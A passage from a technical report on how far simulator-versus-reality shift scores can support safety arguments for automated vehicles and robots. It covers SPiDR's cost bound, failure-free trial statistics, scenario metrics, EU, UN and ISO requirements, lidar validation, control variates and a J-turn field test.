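These bounds are often pessimistic because a drive can differ from its simulated copy without being any less safe. Good steering also removes small errors. Suppose the simulator's errors push the real car 1 mm further off course at each step, with ten steps per second. If the controller corrects 5% of the total error per step, the error never exceeds 2 cm. If it corrects nothing, the error reaches 36 m after an hour. If the car's response increases the error by 1% per step, the car is 14 m off course after 50 seconds. The distance per step is the same in all three cases, so a useful guarantee must account for how the vehicle responds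 to errors.

### A safety guarantee based on W1

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, obtain a guarantee by making an assumption about those responses. They train a robot in many simulators with randomly chosen physical settings and want to limit its total "cost" on the real system. Each unsafe step has a cost, and a discount factor γ just below 1 gives later steps less weight. Their bound is

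real cost ≤ simulated cost + γ/(1 − γ) × L × average W1 per step

L is the fastest rate at which the expected future cost can change with the state, for example per metre of position. The factor γ/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter. With γ = 0.99, it is 99, or about 10 seconds at ten steps per second. If L is 2 per metre and the average W1 is 0.001 m, the real cost is at most 0.2 higher than the simulated cost. A policy with a simulated cost of 9.8 is then certain to meet a limit of 10 on the real cost.

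This avoids the problem with yes-or-no events because the expected future cost can change gradually even though a collision either happens or doesn't. But L can be large near a collision. If a collision costs 1 and moving the car by 0.1 m makes the difference between no collision and a certain one, L is at least 10 per metre. Keeping the added collision risk below one in a million over an hour, with about 36,000 steps that matter, would then require a W1 per step of about 3 trillionths of a metre, much less than the width of an atom. The guarantee is useful for frequent, moderate costs over short periods, but not for failures this rare.

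An example from As and colleagues also shows that no simulator is accurate enough to guarantee safety if a policy uses up its whole cost limit in simulation. In the example, one action can lead to a state with a cost of 1 at every later step. The probability of reaching that state is 0.51 in simulation and 0.52 in reality, a mismatch of 0.01. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a cost limit of 50.49, the policy meets the limit exactly in simulation, but its real cost is 51.48. A smaller mismatch reduces the excess, but the policy still breaks the limit.

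Their training method, SPiDR, therefore adds a penalty to the cost. The exact penalty would require L and the true W1, which are unknown without real data. SPiDR instead uses several randomly varied simulators to predict the next state, and penalises actions for which the predictions disagree. The proof that this substitute penalty is large enough assumes that the real system is close to the average of the simulators. If all the simulators leave out the same effect, their predictions can agree and still be wrong.

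| Assumption | How it could fail in driving |
|---|---|
| Expected future cost changes gradually with the state | A few centimetres separate a near miss from a collision |
| The real system is close to the average simulator | Every simulator leaves out the same tyre behaviour |
| The same state and action have the same cost in simulation and reality | An empty lidar reading means a clear lane in simulation but may hide a dark car on the road |

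As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two real machines, a small remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. They trained the policies in simulation, then tested each one five times on the car and ten times on the robot. For the robot, the cost counted the steps on which any joint was near the end of its range. SPiDR's policies stayed within the cost limit on both machines. Policies trained with randomly varied simulators and without a penalty met the limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it in reality.

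Wider variation did not remove the need for the penalty. In a separate simulated test, the training simulator left out tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour. Extending the range of throttle settings from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 still produced policies that broke the limit.

Setting the strength of the penalty involved some testing on the real system. For this, As and colleagues recommend starting with a strong penalty and reducing it until the measured cost is close to the limit. If the initial penalty is strong enough, the first run is safe and later runs only improve performance. But simulation alone cannot establish how strong the initial penalty must be.

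A later comparison, in Han and Feng's *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), was less favourable. They tested SPiDR in simulated environments that differed from the training ones. Its average cost was 11.20 on a navigation task, above the limit of 10, and 18.53 on a task in which a car follows human-driven traffic, below the limit of 20. As and colleagues had reported that SPiDR met the limit on the same navigation task, but the two teams used different learning algorithms and test conditions.

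Han and Feng's own method had average costs of 8.86 and 16.80. It uses data collected after deployment to estimate which kind of environment the car is in, and it drives more cautiously while that estimate is uncertain. Their cost bound without the extra caution is

real cost ≤ limit + L × error in the estimated environment

The guarantee assumes that the real environment falls within the range of the training simulators. Han and Feng tested beyond that range, so their good results there are experimental evidence and do not follow from the proof. Both teams also limit average cost, which can be acceptable over many drives even if a few go badly wrong.

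### Rare conditions and failure-free tests

A rare but complete sensor failure can have almost no effect on a shift score. Suppose the real sensor matches the simulated one in 99.9% of frames and returns nonsense in the other 0.1%. Those frames can change the CDF by at most 0.001 at any point, so KS is at most 0.001. For ranges between 0 and 200 m, W1 is at most 0.2 m. At ten frames a second, 0.1% of an hour is 36 frames. If they are consecutive, a car at 20 m/s travels 72 m without usable data.

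The standard KS test would need about 3.7 million independent readings from each source before a KS of 0.001 became significant. A comparison limited to the condition that causes the failure, such as low sun directly ahead, could show a KS close to 1 with a few dozen readings. But engineers would first have to know which condition causes the failure.

Counting failures directly takes many trials to show that failures are rare. If a failure has probability p in each of n independent trials, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Ten thousand trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 0.03%, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

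A simulator can run three million trials, but they only limit the simulated failure rate. The limit for the road is

real failure rate ≤ 3/n + TV

where TV compares the simulated and real outcomes. With a TV of 0.01 and 10,000 failure-free simulated runs, the limit is 1.03%. With ten billion runs, it is still 1%. Once 3/n is much smaller than TV, further simulated runs add almost nothing to the argument.

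The same rule explains why it takes so long to measure fatality rates through road tests. If human drivers have one death per 130 million km, which is close to recent American figures, showing with 95% confidence that a driverless system's rate is no higher requires about 390 million km without a death. That is more than the roughly 320 million km that Waymo reports without a human driver. If one death occurs during the test, the distance rises to about 620 million km. These figures assume that each kilometre provides independent evidence, that the software does not change, and that the test roads are as difficult as the roads in the human statistics.

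### Why matching the recordings is not coverage

Developers can make a shift score very small by having the simulator copy the recordings. But copies make a poor set of tests, because an automated car will also meet situations that nobody has recorded (de Gelder, Hof and colleagues, 2022, *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*).

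The data came from 63 hours of driving by 20 people on a fixed route. The recordings contained 1,150 cases in which the vehicle ahead slowed down and 289 in which another vehicle cut in. Each braking case was described with 53 numbers, including 50 acceleration values, and these 53 were reduced to four. A program then generated new cases by choosing a recorded one at random and slightly changing its four numbers.

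To evaluate the result, they divided the braking cases into a training set X of 920 and a test set Z of 230, and generated a set G of 10,000 new cases from X alone. Their scenario representativeness metric is

M = W(Z, G) + 0.25 × (W(Z, G) − W(X, G))

where W is the Wasserstein distance between two sets and a lower M is better. If the generated cases are much closer to the training set than to the test set, the program has probably copied the training data, and the second part of the formula raises the score. Direct copying scored 0.967, and the generated variations scored 0.843. The plain distance W(Z, G) was about the same for both, so it could not distinguish copying from useful variation.

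De Gelder and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment with a known distribution. With a small test set, direct copying scored best on the plain distance. With 10,000 test cases, which gave a much better estimate of the true distance, the generated variations scored better. For cut-ins, adding the penalty raised the correlation with this better estimate from 0.824 to 0.987. They chose the weight of 0.25 because it worked well in these experiments, and do not yet know how it depends on the amount of data.

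A good score on this metric does not mean that rare, dangerous cases occur at the right frequency in the simulation. Suppose one kind of sudden braking leads to a collision half the time. If it makes up 1 in 10,000 real cases but only 1 in 100,000 simulated ones, the simulated collision rate from this cause is ten times too low. Yet this difference in frequency changes KS on any measured quantity by less than 0.0001.

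Importance sampling does not correct this error. Engineers simulate dangerous cases more often than they occur, then reduce the weight of each result to match its estimated real frequency. This lets them measure a small failure rate with far fewer runs. But if the estimated frequency of a case is ten times too low, its contribution to the final failure rate is also ten times too low.

De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that their program is unlikely to generate emergency braking or a reckless cut-in if the recordings contain nothing similar, even with importance sampling. Comparing its output with the test set would not reveal the omission, because the test set comes from the same 63 hours of recordings. By the 3/n rule, an event that never occurred in those 63 hours could happen as often as once every 21 hours on the same route.

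## Using shift scores in a safety argument

A safety argument consists of a claim about how safe something is, the evidence for the claim, and the reasoning that connects the two. Engineers call the written version a safety case. The claim might be that an automatic braking system brakes without cause less than once in two million kilometres. Test drives, simulated runs and code reviews could all be evidence. In the reasoning, engineers have to explain why, for example, a result from a dry simulated street is relevant to a real street in the rain.

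A shift score cannot support the main claim of a safety argument by itself, because real failure rates can be far higher than simulated ones even when the score is small. It can support more limited claims in three parts of the argument.

| Use of the score | Narrowest defensible claim | Evidence that must accompany it |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a simulator is fit for a stated use | Simulated and real values of this quantity differ by less than a stated limit under these conditions | The reason for the limit, the score's statistical uncertainty, and paired tests of the component's outputs |
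| Screening simulated data | The rejected scenes are unlike real ones in this representation | A test of the screen on known good and bad scenes, and the failures among the rejected scenes |
| Raising an alarm after deployment | The data have changed since the reference period | The false-alarm rate, labelled samples from the road, and a plan for responding to an alarm |

Screening can make a component look safer than it is. Suppose a detector fails in 10 of 1,000 simulated scenes, and the screen rejects 50 scenes that include 6 of the failures. The failure rate drops from 1% to 0.42%, although the detector has not changed. The six scenes may contain rendering faults, but they may also be rare hazards that look unlike the recordings because the fleet has never encountered them, so someone has to inspect them before excluding them. A scene that passes the screen may still have faults that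 the representation does not capture.

An alarm threshold needs to allow for ordinary variation. If a company checks 20 quantities every week at the 5% significance level, it will get about one false alarm a week even if nothing has changed. At the 0.1% level, it will get about one a year. But with enough data, real but harmless changes also become significant, such as the roadworks that Lu and colleagues found when comparing two weeks of driving. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety, because a conditional shift can leave the score unchanged. Regularly labelling a small random sample can reveal such a shift if the shift is common enough.

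### What the rules and standards ask for

EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, includes a detailed credibility assessment for simulation. A manufacturer has to document five things:

- how it manages versions of the simulation
- the experience of the people who validate and use it
- the purpose, assumptions and limits of the models
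- the origin and quality of the data
- the checks on the software, its agreement with reality and its remaining uncertainty

The regulation suggests comparing detection rates, positions and speeds over time, time to collision, or the moment braking starts. It also calls for indicators of "the statistical comparability between two sets of data". W1 and KS would fit that description, but the regulation does not name them or set a numerical limit for any distance. The manufacturer defines the limit when it analyses the simulation and must justify the tolerance as acceptable for the purpose of the test.

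Besides meeting that limit, the manufacturer must estimate how uncertainty in the models' inputs, parameters and structure affects the results, then add a suitable safety margin. For example, if the simulated stopping position is uncertain by 0.4 m and the real car must stop at least 1 m before a crossing, the simulated car should stop at least 1.4 m before it. The approval authority reviews the documents and may carry out physical tests.

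The validation scenarios must be sufficient to show that the simulation will perform the same way outside them. This requirement is especially hard to meet because no score computed on those scenarios can establish it. The manufacturer needs either a physical reason to expect the same accuracy elsewhere or tests on scenarios it did not use for tuning.

After approval, the manufacturer must report every year on safety-relevant events and show that the vehicles' performance is consistent with the earlier assessment. A shift alarm could help find changes worth investigating, but the report covers events and performance on the road.

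*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. It adds requirements for automated valet parking as a step towards removing the limit of 1,500 registrations per type each year for such vehicles. It does not change the credibility assessment.

The United Nations rules are at an earlier stage. UN News (2026) reports that a UN forum approved common rules for automated driving in June. The rules require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria. They take the form of two legal instruments, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, because countries approve vehicles under different systems. The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft UN Regulation in July with a six-month objection period, so it is not yet in force as of October 2026. It will not bind countries that object to it.

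Both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the co-chair of the drafting group, who spoke at a March meeting whose report is reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft Global Technical Regulation as a "safety assurance" approach without explicit performance metrics. A June proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would also require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. None of these sources mentions a numerical limit on the distance between simulated and real data, and such a limit would fit poorly with the approach they describe.

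ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is not good enough for the situation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises its requirements. A developer first sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, then chooses test methods and justifies that they can show the system meets it. The tests must cover known and unknown hazardous scenarios. For the unknown ones, the standard recommends long-term fleet tests and exploratory driving on real roads.

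The standard's worked example sets a numerical limit on failures, not on data. It concerns an automatic braking system that might brake without cause, and it limits such events to the rate at which human drivers have rear-end collisions. To use invented figures, if a country's vehicles had 300,000 such collisions in a year over 600 billion km of driving, the rate would be one every 2 million km. It would then take about 6 million km of driving without an unintended braking event to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit. Betschinske and colleagues also reviewed ways to reduce the necessary driving and found gaps or other serious shortcomings in all of them. They conclude that none can fully replace tests on real roads.

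UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also centres on a safety case. It sets no pass mark for driving performance or for how far a simulator may differ from reality, so the developer has to choose and defend the criteria.

### Deriving a limit from the intended use

One requirement Elster lists for a validation metric is that it should not contain an acceptance criterion. The metric measures the difference, but how much difference is tolerable depends on the intended use, so someone has to derive the limit for each use.

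For a braking system, engineers can find the limit by adding errors to the measured range and observing when the car's behaviour changes too much. Suppose they want the simulation to predict the stopping position to within 0.3 m, and the software brakes when the measured range drops below a fixed value. If every range is 0.1 m too long, the car brakes and stops 0.1 m closer to the obstacle, so a constant error of 0.3 m would use up the whole tolerance. Errors in the simulated brakes and the computer's timing also affect the stopping position, so the engineers might allow 0.1 m for each of the three sources. The lidar model then passes if the upper confidence limit of its range bias is below 0.1 m.

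Random errors need a separate limit. If the software estimates closing speed from two ranges taken 0.1 seconds apart, a constant bias cancels out. But if one range is 3 cm too long and the next 3 cm too short, the estimated speed is wrong by 0.6 m/s. The double validation metric is useful here because it separates bias from scatter.

A limit derived from constant errors does not protect against rare large ones, even if W1 is the same. The engineers have to repeat the experiment with bursts of large errors and set limits on how often the bursts may occur and how long they may last.

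A lidar example shows what can happen when the limit is based on the sensor instead of on how the sensor is used. *Introducing a Development Method for Active Perception Sensor Simulations* (2025), which Elster co-wrote, compares a simulated lidar with three real units of the same model.

The team placed a bright, matt target at ten distances of up to 90 m in a corridor at night and recorded 2,000 frames with each unit. They tuned the simulation to the first half of one unit's frames and validated it on the second half, using only the central beam. The simulation would pass if it differed from that unit by no more than the other two real units did.

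Most of the checks on range bias failed. Between the first two validation recordings, the simulation's bias changed by at most 0.26 mm, but the permitted interval narrowed from about 9 mm to about 4 mm. The team concluded that two comparison units were too few to set a meaningful interval, so they used the manufacturer's stated accuracy of ±3 cm instead. Every check then passed.

A calculation supports their diagnosis. The rule accepts only values within the range of the three real units. If the units differ at random, a fourth real lidar of the same model is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among them, so the rule would reject it half the time. That is too strict for a simulated sensor. With 39 real units, the rule would reject another real one only 5% of the time.

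The replacement limit is more reasonable, but the team chose it after the simulation had failed, which makes the pass less convincing. They also based it on the data sheet rather than on the requirements of any driving software. In the braking example, 3 cm would be well within the 0.1 m allowed for bias, so an adequate model would have failed the earlier limits of a few millimetres. For other software, 3 cm might be too much. The team acknowledge that the original limits seem strict and suggest considering the system under test in future. They present the lidar model as a demonstration of their method, and its results don't cover dark targets or rain.

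### Combining paired real and simulated tests

Simulation can also reduce the number of real tests needed to estimate a failure rate, even if the simulator is biased. Engineers run a set of scenarios both on the road or track and in simulation, then run many more scenarios in simulation alone. They estimate the real failure rate as

real rate in the pairs − b × (simulated rate in the pairs − simulated rate in all the extra runs)

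The term in brackets corrects for luck in the choice of scenarios. If the simulated car fails more often in the paired scenarios than in the extra ones, the paired scenarios were probably harder than average, and the formula lowers the estimate of the real failure rate. The best value of b is the covariance between real and simulated outcomes divided by the variance of the simulated ones. Statisticians call this method control variates.

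Suppose engineers run 100 paired tests with these results:

| | Fails in simulation | Passes in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on the track | 11 | 1 |
| Passes on the track | 4 | 84 |

In the pairs, the real failure rate is 12% and the simulated rate is 15%. In 10,000 further simulated scenarios, the rate is 10%. With these numbers, b is about 0.72, so the corrected estimate is 12% − 0.72 × (15% − 10%), or 8.4%. The standard error drops from about 3.2 to 2.0 percentage points.

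With ample simulation, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − c² times its original value, where c is the correlation between the paired outcomes.

| Correlation c | Remaining variance | Number of ordinary real tests that 100 paired tests are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 110 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 133 |
| 0.79 (the example above) | 37% | about 270 |
| 0.9 | 19% | about 530 |

A small shift score does not guarantee any saving. If the real and simulated cars each fail in 10% of scenarios, but the failures are unrelated, W1 between the outcomes is zero and so is c. A simulator that always places the car 1 m too close to an obstacle has a W1 of 1 m, but its distances can be perfectly correlated with the real ones and very useful for estimating their average.

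*Sim2Val* (Luo et al., 2025) applies control variates to automated driving and a four-legged robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela et al., 2025) applies a closely related method, prediction-powered inference, to robot arms and reports a 20 to 25% reduction in real trials. In the formula above, that reduction would correspond to a correlation of 0.45 to 0.5, far below the 0.9 that makes each real test as informative as five.

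The method is weakest for rare failures. If 1,000 real tests produce no failures, the real outcomes are all the same, so b is zero and the simulated runs do not change the estimate. The engineers also can't measure c for failures they have never observed. When failures are rare and equally common in both settings, c is roughly the share of real failures that also occur in simulation, so a correlation of 0.9 means the simulator reproduces about nine in ten of them. If the simulated car fails in every scenario where the real one does, but also in nine times as many others, c is only about 0.32 and the variance falls by 10%.

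Even the full saving at c = 0.9 would still leave about 570,000 of the three million real trials needed to measure rare failures. Engineers can instead compare a quantity that varies from run to run, such as the closest distance to a pedestrian, which makes c much easier to measure. But a precise estimate of the average distance does not show how often the distance reaches zero.

The paired scenarios must also be a random sample from the same mix as the extra simulated ones. If engineers take only the easier scenarios to the track, the formula gives a misleading result for the rest. But they may have no safe way to test dangerous manoeuvres there.

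### Using simulation to choose real tests

Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) faced this problem with the J-turn in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*. In a J-turn, a reversing car spins 180° and continues in the same direction, now driving forwards. They used simulation to choose where to try it with a real car, then checked the simulator against the real measurements.

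The controller had a reported success rate of 90% under the conditions in which its developers had tuned it. Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran it in CARLA under 1,152 combinations of weather, starting conditions and control settings. They counted a trial as a success if the car rotated 180°, give or take 10°, and had stopped spinning and sliding by the end. Only 195 trials (16.9%) succeeded.

That figure is not an estimate of the success rate on real roads, because it gives equal weight to every combination, including control settings that nobody may want to use. A quarter of the trials began half a second after the program had placed the car in the scene, and none of those passed. The team think the car was probably still settling on its suspension, in which case these failures would be partly an artefact of the simulation. Without these trials, the pass rate is 22.6%.

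The definition of success affected which settings looked safest. The team's test software also had a looser built-in score that counted any rotation after the manoeuvre had ended. One combination of settings did best on that score, with a 54.2% success rate. The same combination never succeeded under the stricter test, because the car had typically turned only 158° when the manoeuvre ended and reached 180° while coasting afterwards.

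For the real tests, the team chose a low reversing speed of about 6 m/s and drove a Mini Cooper through two J-turns in an open car park. Both turns were within the 10° tolerance.

| Measure | First real turn | Second real turn | Average of accepted simulated turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak rate of rotation | 40°/s | 128°/s | 150°/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² | 17.0 m/s² |
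| Peak roll | 2.6° | 1.9° | 0.25° |

Chandra Shekar and colleagues conclude that three measures transfer from simulation to the real car: the change of heading, the sideslip (the angle between where the car points and where it is going) and the rate of rotation corrected for speed. They found that forces and roll do not transfer.

The negative result is more convincing than the positive one. The simulated turns in the table had to be close to 180° to be accepted, so their average angle was bound to match any successful real turn. The team calculated the real sideslip from the change of heading, assuming a constant direction of travel, rather than measuring it directly. That method gives a peak sideslip near 90° for any car that turns through 180°, so the match with the simulated 85° adds little evidence.

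The simulated and real rotation rates also match only loosely. In 98 simulated runs under the original conditions, the peak rate was 208°/s and the peak speed was 12.8 m/s, which gives about 16° per metre travelled. Dividing the two real peak rates by the reported real peak speed of 5.6 m/s gives about 7° and 23° per metre. These figures are rough because the peak rate and peak speed need not occur at the same moment.

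Two successes also leave the real success rate very uncertain. Even if it were only 22%, two turns would both succeed about 5% of the time. The simulation predicted at most 44% acceptance at this speed, so the result supports the claim that the turn can work there, but not that it is reliable.

The errors in sideways acceleration and roll are too large for two unusual turns to explain. In simulation, the sideways acceleration was between 3.5 and 11 times the real value, while the roll was only about a tenth of the real value. In a real car, stronger sideways acceleration causes more roll, so the simulator cannot be right about both. The team suspects that the simulated car's suspension is too stiff.

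The simulation was supposed to guide the choice of test sites and speeds by identifying turns that stay well within the car's physical limits. But it exaggerates acceleration, which makes a turn look more dangerous than it is, and understates roll, which makes the turn look safer. At 6 m/s the real car had plenty of margin. Before trying faster turns, engineers would have to correct the suspension model or set the roll limit from real measurements, raising the speed in small steps.
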